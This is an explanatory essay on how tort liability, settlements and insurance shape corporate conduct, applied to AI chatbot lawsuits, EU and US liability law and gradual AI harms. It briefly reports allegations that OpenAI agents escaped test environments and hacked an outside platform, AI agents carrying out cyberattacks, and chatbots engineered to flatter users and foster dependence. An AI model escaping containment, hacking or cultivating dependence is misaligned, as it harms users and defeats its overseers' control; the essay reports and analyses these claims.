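3M completed its exit from PFAS manufacturing on schedule. However, ChemSec's *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026) counts about 14,000 3M products that still contain the chemicals, after the company removed them from almost 7,000. ChemSec campaigns against hazardous chemicals, but its count comes from 3M's own website. 3M now gets the remaining PFAS through its suppliers, so some of the production has probably moved to other companies.

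### Which settlement terms affect the next decision?

Most tort money looks backward because a court measures damages by a loss that has already happened. Once a company owes the money, it owes the same amount whatever it does next. A company that cares only about profit will stop a harmful practice if

L + P + F > G

where G is the profit it would lose by stopping for a year, L is the new liability it expects from continuing for that year, P is the extra amount it would owe under the settlement, and F is the expected penalty for breaking the settlement's rules.

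Suppose the practice earns $200 million a year. A $5 billion lump sum for past harm does not change P, F or G. It may raise L, because the company learns that plaintiffs can win. But the company also gets a release, and if that covers future claims over the same conduct, L can fall, so a very large settlement could make it cheaper to continue the practice.

| Settlement term | How it reaches conduct | When it changes the next decision |
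|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | Warns of more suits, which may raise L | The company expects to pay again if it continues |
| Payments tied to sales | Add a cost to each sale, which raises P | The added cost exceeds the profit on some sales, or a safer product pays less |
| Earmarked abatement fund | Pays others to reduce the harm | The company's bill rises or falls with the harm that remains |
| Conduct terms with an auditor | Create a penalty for breaking the rules, which raises F | The chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the profit from breaking the rules |
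| Terms that bind a whole industry | Stop competitors from taking customers, which lowers G | The company would stop if its rivals had to, and new firms cannot escape the rules |

The tobacco charge is the same for every kind of cigarette, so it gives companies no reason to make a less harmful one. A charge that rose with the danger of the product could give them that reason, if regulators could measure the danger.

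Abatement funds can do a lot of good without changing how the company behaves. Dunning reports that Teva had to provide either $1.2 billion worth of an overdose-reversal drug or $240 million in cash, with each state choosing between them. That could save lives, but Teva owes the same amount whether overdoses rise or fall. The failed 1997 tobacco deal would have given companies a direct interest in reducing youth smoking by tying part of their payments to it.

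Conduct terms can work even when the company expects no more lawsuits. If breaking a rule earns $200 million and an auditor has a 40 per cent chance of noticing, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter it. Binding the whole industry can lower the penalty needed. If most of the $200 million comes from customers who would otherwise move to a rival, and equal rules for everyone cut the loss from complying to $50 million, a penalty of just over $125 million is enough. Meta's settlement combines an auditor with incentives to bind competitors, so in principle it reaches future conduct more directly than a payment alone. But the auditor's access will have little effect on Meta's conduct if breaking the terms costs the company less than following them.

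### Can liability teach companies not to look?

Internal records helped plaintiffs defeat the tobacco and opioid companies, and other companies could decide to keep fewer records. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, argues that companies will avoid research if it puts them at a disadvantage in court. Engstrom notes that many experts similarly believe malpractice suits discourage doctors from disclosing mistakes.

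Liability gives companies an incentive to keep problems out of sight. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of medical device submit some reports of problems to a database that the public could not see, and it received 5.8 million of them. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely, while additional hidden reports had no effect. But they found no sign that companies used the hidden database to conceal serious injuries. Companies with more deaths and injuries filed fewer hidden reports, partly because the FDA did not allow them to report deaths there.

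There is better evidence that companies delay improvements. Plaintiffs can use a redesign to argue that the original product was defective, although some states limit this. In Galasso and Luo's data, new product applications stayed low until the litigation ended, however long that took, and then recovered. People in the industry told them that companies worried about how a redesign would look in court.

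A duty to test can reverse the incentive to avoid research. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its product will do $400 million of harm. A $5 million study would reveal the danger in time for a $50 million redesign that halves the harm. But the study would also give plaintiffs evidence, so the chance that the company has to pay would rise from 30 to 80 per cent.

Without the study, the company expects to pay $24 million. With it, the expected cost is $47 million, including the study and the possible redesign, so the company prefers not to do the study. Society would gain $25 million on average from it. Margaret Berger proposed that courts make it easier to sue companies that had failed to test. If this raised the company's chance of paying to 80 per cent when it had not tested, its expected cost without the study would be $64 million, and testing would be cheaper.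 But a company that failed to test might also have to pay for illnesses its product did not cause.

A duty to disclose needs a serious penalty too. American law already required chemical companies to report evidence of substantial risks to the EPA. 3M gave the agency a study of PFAS toxicity in rats, but DuPont did not disclose its internal studies of workers' health, according to Dunning. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million, less than six hours of its sales, to settle EPA claims that it had withheld information about one of the chemicals.

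Settlements can also require disclosure, as when Johnson & Johnson agreed to share clinical trial data on opioids. This lets outside researchers look for harms that the company has missed or does not want to find. Only existing data can be shared, so a duty to disclose is of little use for a new product without a duty to test it.

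## What have lawsuits over AI achieved so far?

Lawsuits over AI chatbots have won confidential settlements for several families and have probably led companies to add some safety features sooner. But according to Moen's survey of court records, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), no court had found a chatbot maker liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, and none seems to have done so by early December.

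Courts have decided a few smaller disputes over what chatbots said. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website's chatbot gave wrong information about refunds, but that ruling was against a company using a chatbot, not an AI developer. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. Copyright suits have led to much larger known payments, such as the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors over pirated books.

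### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after long, intimate conversations with one of these characters. That October she sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, along with its two founders and Google.

The company argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app is a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, rather than the ideas it expresses. She ruled that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She also kept Google in the case, although it said it was only an investor and service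 provider.

The ruling allowed Garcia to begin discovery, but she still had to prove her claims, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling. Its distinction between expression and design resembles the one between posts and features in the social media suits, but is harder to apply. If a chatbot tells a lonely teenager that it loves him, a court could treat the message as expression or as the result of how the company trained the chatbot.

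Section 230 should protect chatbot makers less than social media companies, because it covers information that someone else provided, and a chatbot composes its own answers. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have already rejected this defence for chatbots. But Section 230 was not among the main defences that Conway considered, so the question is probably still open.

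The parties agreed in principle to settle in January 2026, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). Garcia and three other families dropped their suits permanently in October. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) expected lengthy further litigation over the questions these deals left open. Because the terms are secret, other companies have little idea what a similar injury would cost them.

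### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

A referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October 2026, and Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy the next day. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

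Investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in 2023. A year later, its founders and dozens of employees left for Google in a $2.7 billion deal (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In December 2026, the winning bid for the app, brand and AI models was just over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney bid another $20 million, mainly for a licence to use some of the technology.

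The two bids include $44.7 million in cash, about five months of the company's losses. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid first, so injured users who have not settled may receive little. The court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

Character.ai wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer could then run the same chatbot without taking on liability for earlier injuries. Someone who used the app at 14 might not connect it with a lasting illness until 20. By then the old company will probably have no money, and section 524(g), which created trusts for future asbestos victims, does not cover chatbots.

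That person could still sue the founders or Google, neither of which is bankrupt. They might also be able to sue the buyer if they never had proper notice of the sale. On that ground, a federal appeals court in 2016 let some owners of General Motors cars with faulty ignition switches sue the reorganised company.

State attorneys general have tried to use Character.AI's bankruptcy to obtain rules for how the company operates, after negotiating with it unsuccessfully before it filed. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that they want any buyer to check ages properly, limit minors' conversations and remove characters that pose as doctors, therapists or lawyers. Forty attorneys general signed the filing that made these requests. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the company's existing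 limits on minors are voluntary, and a buyer could reverse them.

Attorneys general also object to the sale of private chats, some of which discuss users' mental health. The company answers in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it will not transfer any accounts or data of users under 18. This may not protect all children because, according to the states, the app relied on weak age checks until 2025 and probably recorded many minors as adults.

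The states have some bargaining power because bankruptcy halts most private suits but generally does not stop a government from enforcing consumer protection law. Kentucky, which sued the company in January 2026, can still seek a court order requiring the company to change its conduct, but the state would have to join the other creditors to collect a penalty.

### The private suits against OpenAI

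OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faces dozens of private suits. A San Francisco court is now handling many of them together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (proceeding No. 5431), under California's equivalent of multidistrict litigation. They focus largely on GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes three suits it filed in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly convinced him that life was suffering. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of conversations with ChatGPT left them with psychosis. The claims include product liability, negligence and invasion of privacy.

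Other suits involve physical illness or violence. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after the chatbot allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

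Plaintiffs suing over chatbots have an advantage over smokers and asbestos workers, because saved chat logs can show exactly what the chatbot told the user and when. Asbestos workers often have to rely on memories of which brands they handled decades earlier. But a log cannot show what the user would have done without the chatbot, so specific causation will still be difficult to prove where someone was already ill or in crisis.

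### Nine states sue OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. The eight states share outside lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are the same. A group of 42 states led by New York is investigating the company, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

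The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it knew of serious dangers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints also describe the company's age rating for its app and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more on safety research as misleading. The states say that OpenAI made ChatGPT flatter users and imitate emotion to keep them dependent on it. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

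This is largely the consumer protection approach the states used against Meta. Besides penalties, the eight states want changes to ChatGPT. They also want to ban OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Reuters reporting cited by Platformer. No settlement in the earlier mass torts restricted a company's research in this way, and a judge would find it hard to decide whether OpenAI had met the condition.

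OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for young users, including parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate versions of its models. It also says rules should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". That is a fair objection to regulating by lawsuit, but it doesn't address the accusation of deception. Platformer expects the company to also argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that many of the people harmed were already in crisis.

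All the complaints also draw on OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The count is unusual because it concerns how a company tests its systems, including ones it may never sell. A state can easily show that its residents saw a false safety claim, but Iowa may find it harder to show how a test inside OpenAI affected them.

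### Nearly all the cases involve an identifiable injury

Most of these suits are about a person who died or fell ill and a conversation that may have contributed. Even the states, which do not have to prove individual injuries, rely heavily on such examples. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states also mention harm to critical thinking, which could be slow and widespread, but it is a minor part of their case.

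One suit filed in November 2026 has no injured individual. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other campaign groups, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of building systems they cannot control. According to the complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked an outside platform, and the company did not notice for days. The groups ask for a court order instead of damages. They quote Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, a suit brought after a catastrophe could compensate only a small part of the loss.

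The groups must first show that they have the right to sue. California's unfair competition law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that an organisation can meet this test by spending its own resources to counter the practice it complains about, so these groups have a plausible argument. But their main concern is a future disaster, and a judge may think that legislators should decide how much of that risk to accept.

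### Did the suits change the products?

Character.AI and OpenAI have added protections since families began suing them, but governments and the press were also pressuring them.

| Change | Earlier lawsuits | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers, December 2024 | Garcia in October; two Texas families in December | Press coverage; a Texas investigation |
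| OpenAI introduces parental controls, September 2025 | Parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sue in August | Press coverage; a federal inquiry into chatbots |
| Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s, October 2025 | More families sue in September | The federal inquiry; a new California law; a Senate bill |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Seven suits in November | Newer models; few users still chose it |
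| OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Florida sues in June | Pressure from other states; competition |

OpenAI's parental controls are the change whose timing most suggests that a lawsuit played a part. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Within a week the company had promised the controls for the following month, and it released them on 29 September. Five weeks is a short time to design such a feature from scratch, so the suit may have sped up work that had already begun.

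The cause of Character.AI's age limit is less clear. California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots about two weeks before Character.AI announced the limit, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors the day before. However, Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called its steps more conservative than those of its peers. The new law and the bill would have applied to its competitors too, so they do not fully explain why Character.AI went further. The lawsuits against it might explain the difference, although it also depended more than most companies on the kind of chat being targeted.

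In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Matthew Bergman, whose firm represents many of the families, hoped other companies would follow Character.AI in setting an age limit. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, compared the limit to the voluntary age ratings that film and video game companies use.

Companies also make safety changes without being sued. In April 2025, four months before the Raine suit, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days because users complained. The lawsuits have probably affected when some protections were introduced and how strict they are, particularly those for children, but there is little evidence yet on whether those protections have reduced harm.

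### Europe makes product claims easier

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbot cases.

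The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Suppose parents in Lyon have evidence that a chatbot worsened their daughter's eating disorder. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the parents need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The court then presumes it unless the company rebuts the presumption.

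Companies normally stop being liable for a product 10 years after putting it on the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. They can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for harms that researchers recognise only after years of use.

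Whether bad advice makes a chatbot a defective product is less certain. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive, information is likewise not a product. A chatbot maker could rely on the ruling and the directive, while a claimant would reply that software which produces dangerous answers is itself defective.

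The directive does not cover purely financial losses, privacy violations or discrimination. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped with some of these. It covered claims based on fault and would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of duty had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system therefore still depends mainly on existing anti-discrimination and national liability law.

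### The United States has not decided

Two American bills would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue their developers. It would settle one of the questions that *Garcia* left open. States could still adopt stronger rules. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some suits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, if the developers publish information about how the systems work and where they fail.

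Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The state's companion chatbot law also lets injured users sue operators that break its safety rules.

Federal preemption could undo some of these state measures. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. It was unclear how far the ban would have affected ordinary tort suits. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. This could weaken suits like the one over the Florida State University shooting.

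Whether a federal AI law displaces state claims will matter as much as how strict it is. The cigarette companies and Monsanto both used federal labelling rules to block state claims, but AI companies have no comparable federal safety standard to rely on. A weak standard that displaced state claims could leave injured people worse off than no standard at all.

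## Could liability restrain AI harms that build up gradually?

Liability could probably restrain some gradual AI harms, mainly where a company deceives people or makes them dependent on its product. It could do much less about lost jobs, or about people losing influence over governments and companies, because both can happen without anyone breaking a legal duty.

### What the gradual harms are

Some people come to rely on a chatbot for affection, or for decisions they would once have made themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it. These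 rates are low, but even 1 in 10,000 would mean 10,000 conversations a day on a service that handles 100 million. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since a chat rarely shows what the user did afterwards.

AI can also erode skills. This is not always a loss, as in Sharma and colleagues' example of people who forget how to navigate by the stars once they have GPS, but it is more serious when people still need the skill. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics followed doctors who had started using AI to help spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before the clinics introduced it.

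Public information may also become less reliable, because AI makes it cheap to produce fake news, propaganda and imitation experts. Even people who are never fooled may come to trust genuine reporting less.

The broadest worry is that people will lose their influence over society as a whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over most of this work, elections could continue while politicians had less and less reason to care about voters. Some oil-rich states already depend little on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Nobody has to intend this outcome, because ordinary business decisions, such as replacing staff to keep up with a competitor, can contribute to it.

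Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios leave out conflict and organised resistance, both of which past technologies have provoked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people who delegate decisions to AI are not disempowered as long as they can still change its objectives and take back the authority. But they could formally keep that ability and lose it in practice. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people still vote but no longer have the expertise to challenge AI systems' decisions. Lawsuits are one way to resist, although Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could make the law too complex for people to use without help.

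### Which harms would a court recognise?

| Harm | Legal injury? | Who could sue? | Can they prove the cause? | Breach of duty? | Can the defendant pay? | Would a remedy come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Yes, if it leads to illness or involves deception | Users, families, states | Hard for one user, easier for a large group | Possibly, through unsafe design or false safety claims | Large developers can, small apps often cannot | Perhaps, since companies can change software quickly |
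| Loss of skill | Rarely, unless someone else gets hurt | Usually a patient or client | Hard | Usually by the professional, not the developer | Usually, through professional insurance | Only after an injury |
| Degraded public information | Only for identifiable victims of fraud or defamation | Those victims, and states in fraud cases | Hard beyond individual cases | Only for some false statements | Often not, if the source is anonymous or abroad | Rarely |
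| Lost jobs | No | Workers, if the employer broke another law | Often | Usually none | Often | Rarely |
| Lost influence over institutions | No | Usually nobody | Very hard | Usually none | Money would not restore it | No, if the loss is permanent |

Lost jobs do well on two of the tests. A translator whose clients switch to ChatGPT may know exactly why her income fell, and OpenAI could afford to compensate her. But the law does not treat losing customers to a fair competitor as an injury. She might have a copyright claim if a developer trained its model on her translations without permission, but that claim would cover the use of her past work, not the loss of her career. The rule is sensible because without it inventors would have to compensate everyone they outcompeted, as the makers of electric lights would have had to compensate candle-makers.

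Loss of political influence fails almost every test for a harm that tort suits can address. American federal courts generally refuse to hear complaints that a plaintiff shares equally with every other citizen. A tort suit also needs a defendant and an event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent or defining event. Even when there is both a defendant and an event, the cause can be hard to establish. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a detailed investigation like the one into a fatal Uber self-driving car crash in 2018 may not show whether the cause was human oversight, the sensors' programming or a wider flaw in the system.

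A student who let a chatbot write all his essays and never learned to write would probably also lose a lawsuit. In 1976 a California court rejected a suit by a man who had graduated from high school with the reading ability of a ten-year-old, partly because many things besides teaching affect how well a child learns. The student would also have to explain why he kept using the chatbot.

Among AI harms that build up gradually, emotional dependence is the most likely to be restrained by liability. Courts already recognise psychiatric illness as an injury, and misleading consumers is illegal even if nobody falls ill. Terms of service are one obstacle. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that developers still sell software "as is" and use these terms to disclaim all liability, which courts stopped makers of physical products from doing decades ago. Such terms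 do not bind a state that sues on its own behalf.

### A worked case: a state sues over AI companions

Suppose a state's public health programme covers 100,000 young people who talk to an AI companion every day. In one year, 6,000 of them need treatment for a mental health crisis, compared with 4,800 in a similar group of 100,000 non-users. The relative risk is 1.25, so the chance that the companion caused any one user's crisis is 20 per cent, and a user who sued would probably lose. The state could instead sue for the cost of treating the 1,200 extra cases, which at $10,000 each would be $12 million a year.

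The company would reply that lonely people are more likely to choose AI companions, so many of these crises would have happened anyway. The state could match users and non-users by age, income and earlier diagnoses, but health records rarely include information about loneliness. The state needs a comparison in which something other than people's feelings determined who had a companion.

After Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in 2025, a state could check whether crises fell among 17-year-olds compared with 18-year-olds, who kept their access. Suppose one in ten people of that age used the app daily, and losing access removed all the extra risk from using it. The crisis rate would fall by 1.2 percentage points among those users, but by only 0.12 points among all 17-year-olds. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a small change, the state would need the records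 of about a million people in each age group, both before and after the limit, but no state has that many 17-year-olds. If the company disclosed who its users were, the records of about 11,000 users in each group would be enough.

This comparison has weaknesses too. Some teenagers would have lied about their age or moved to another app, and suddenly losing a companion could itself cause a crisis.

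The company's own experiments might provide better evidence, since software companies often test new features on randomly chosen users. If a company had tried a more affectionate personality on half the users in a test, and those users mentioned self-harm more often, loneliness could not explain the difference, because chance decided who got the new personality. The state could demand the results in discovery.

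The state would still have to connect the harm to something the company did wrong. If an honest warning and regular breaks would have prevented 400 of the 1,200 cases, the company's wrongdoing accounts for $4 million of the $12 million the state spends each year. The company might also seek credit for money the state saved on users whose companions had kept them well, much as the tobacco companies could point to savings from smokers' early deaths.

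User ratings could help either side. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The company could cite such ratings as proof that its customers were happy. The state could answer that a company training a chatbot to earn high ratings should expect it to encourage dependence.

A court might also reject the whole claim because the state's losses were too indirect, as several courts did when union health funds sued tobacco companies. The state would therefore probably add a consumer protection claim. If the company had falsely told 100,000 users that its companion was good for their mental health, a penalty of $1,000 per user would total $100 million, and the state would not have to prove that the app had caused any crisis. But the penalty would depend on what the company said rather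 than how much harm it did, so a company that made no promises about mental health might pay nothing, no matter how dependent its users became.

### Strict liability and Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed making liability the centrepiece of AI policy. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Courts call such activities "abnormally dangerous" and apply strict liability to them. He expects courts applying negligence law to ask only whether a developer followed standard safety practices, not whether it should have released the model at all. Courts likewise ask whether a driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians.

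Strict liability alone would not deter a disaster too large for any company to pay for. Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that courts charge developers for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), he gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected loss is 100 deaths, or $1 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. If the developer could expect one such smaller accident, a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages to the compensation for that accident.

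Existing law would make this difficult. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness. Also, if the accident itself did $5 million of harm, the punitive award would be 200 times the compensation, far more than the Supreme Court normally allows.

The plan also depends on how many smaller accidents, or "warning shots", come before each disaster. Weil puts the most a company can currently insure at about $10 billion. He calculates that with 1,000 warning shots, punitive damages could cover a disaster 1,000 times larger, or $10 trillion. With ten, they could cover only $100 billion.

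Weil designed the proposal for catastrophes, but strict liability would also help with dependence. An AI companion company would have to pay for illnesses its product caused even if it had followed every standard practice, which is useful when the harm comes from ordinary use. Strict liability would not help the translator, because she would still have no legal injury.

Punitive damages would help less because they depend on an accident that reveals the risk, and people could lose influence over their government without one. In *The limits of liability* (2024), the law professor Weil himself accepts that liability cannot realistically deal with structural harms, long chains of causes or AI-generated misinformation.

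Companies might also learn to prevent warning shots without reducing the larger danger. Weil acknowledges this and would award large punitive damages only where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large one. Similarly, a company that makes AI companions could save lives and avoid most lawsuits by directing suicidal users to a crisis line, while still keeping millions of other users dependent.

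Politicians became much more interested in liability in autumn 2026, mostly because of sudden harms. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for misuse of advanced AI, partly in response to cyberattacks by AI agents. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Trump administration has also embraced liability, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who will pay.

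### Insurers are pulling back

Weil would also make liability insurance compulsory. His plan, as described by Harvard College (2026), would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. That rule would suit hacking or bioweapons better than dependence, since a fairly weak model with a charming personality can still make people dependent. For AI companions, it would make more sense to base the requirement on the number of users and the hours they spend.

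Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses from Verisk, which writes policy wording for American insurers. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August 2026 there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and no standard state-regulated policy to replace the lost cover. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were also spreading through policies for professional mistakes, and that most customers had not checked their cover. These reports do not show what share of businesses has lost cover.

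Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a proper market for AI insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company already competes with Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch to price or cover AI risks, according to an article by one of its employees published by the Institute for Law & AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that the large insurer Munich Re also offers AI liability cover through its subsidiary HSB, but warns that insurance can make developers careless unless liability depends on specific safety checks.

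Insurers have sometimes made technology safer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. An insurer can easily check whether a company uses it. An insurer could also check whether a companion app verifies ages or limits session length, but judging whether the companion's personality is manipulative would be harder.

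Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance is most likely to reduce harm from rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. He thinks it adds less when a product hurts its own users, because customers can go elsewhere. This reasoning seems weak for AI companions, since dependent users may be the least likely to leave. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though the company did not fund his research.

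Most large developers could pay even without insurance. Trout considers it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurance could cover, would exhaust the assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. He was less sure about Anthropic, but it has since gone public at a value of more than $1 trillion. Small companies may be unable to pay, as Character.AI's bankruptcy showed. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the same weakness among young companies that offer AI legal advice.

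Even a generous insurance policy might cover little of a slow, widespread harm. Trout gives the example of a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits. If the policy pays at most $5 million for each underlying error, the insurer owes at most $5 million for all 50 suits. An insurer could similarly treat 10,000 claims over the design of one AI companion as arising from a single error.

Insurance also has no effect on harms nobody can sue over. Comments on the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) say that, in general, insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer that expects no claims over lost political influence has no reason to charge for the risk.

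### Records, public nuisance and a levy

Developers could be much easier to hold responsible if they had to keep and disclose the right records. Other comments published by the Institute for Law & AI argue that transparency rules would make liability more efficient. For AI companions, the useful records would include users' ages, hours of use, signs of crisis and the results of experiments on the companion's personality. An independent body could match these records with health records without giving the state anyone's name, which would solve the problem of the million teenagers in the worked case.

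California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report on risks and safeguards, but it focuses on catastrophes. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that the law caps financial penalties at $1 million and, unlike a bill the governor had vetoed, does not focus on liability for harm.

Disclosure could also help with harms that courts do not recognise. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Voters and legislators could respond to these figures even though nobody could sue over them.

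A state or city could also bring a public nuisance claim, for instance to get money for counselling. Courts in Oklahoma and Rhode Island rejected nuisance claims over opioids and lead paint partly because the companies no longer controlled the products after selling them. That reasoning would not protect a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers and can change it quickly. But a court could decide, as Oklahoma's did, that the harm was to individual users and not to a right shared by the public. Misinformation affects the public more directly, but a nuisance suit over it would probably fail on free-speech grounds.

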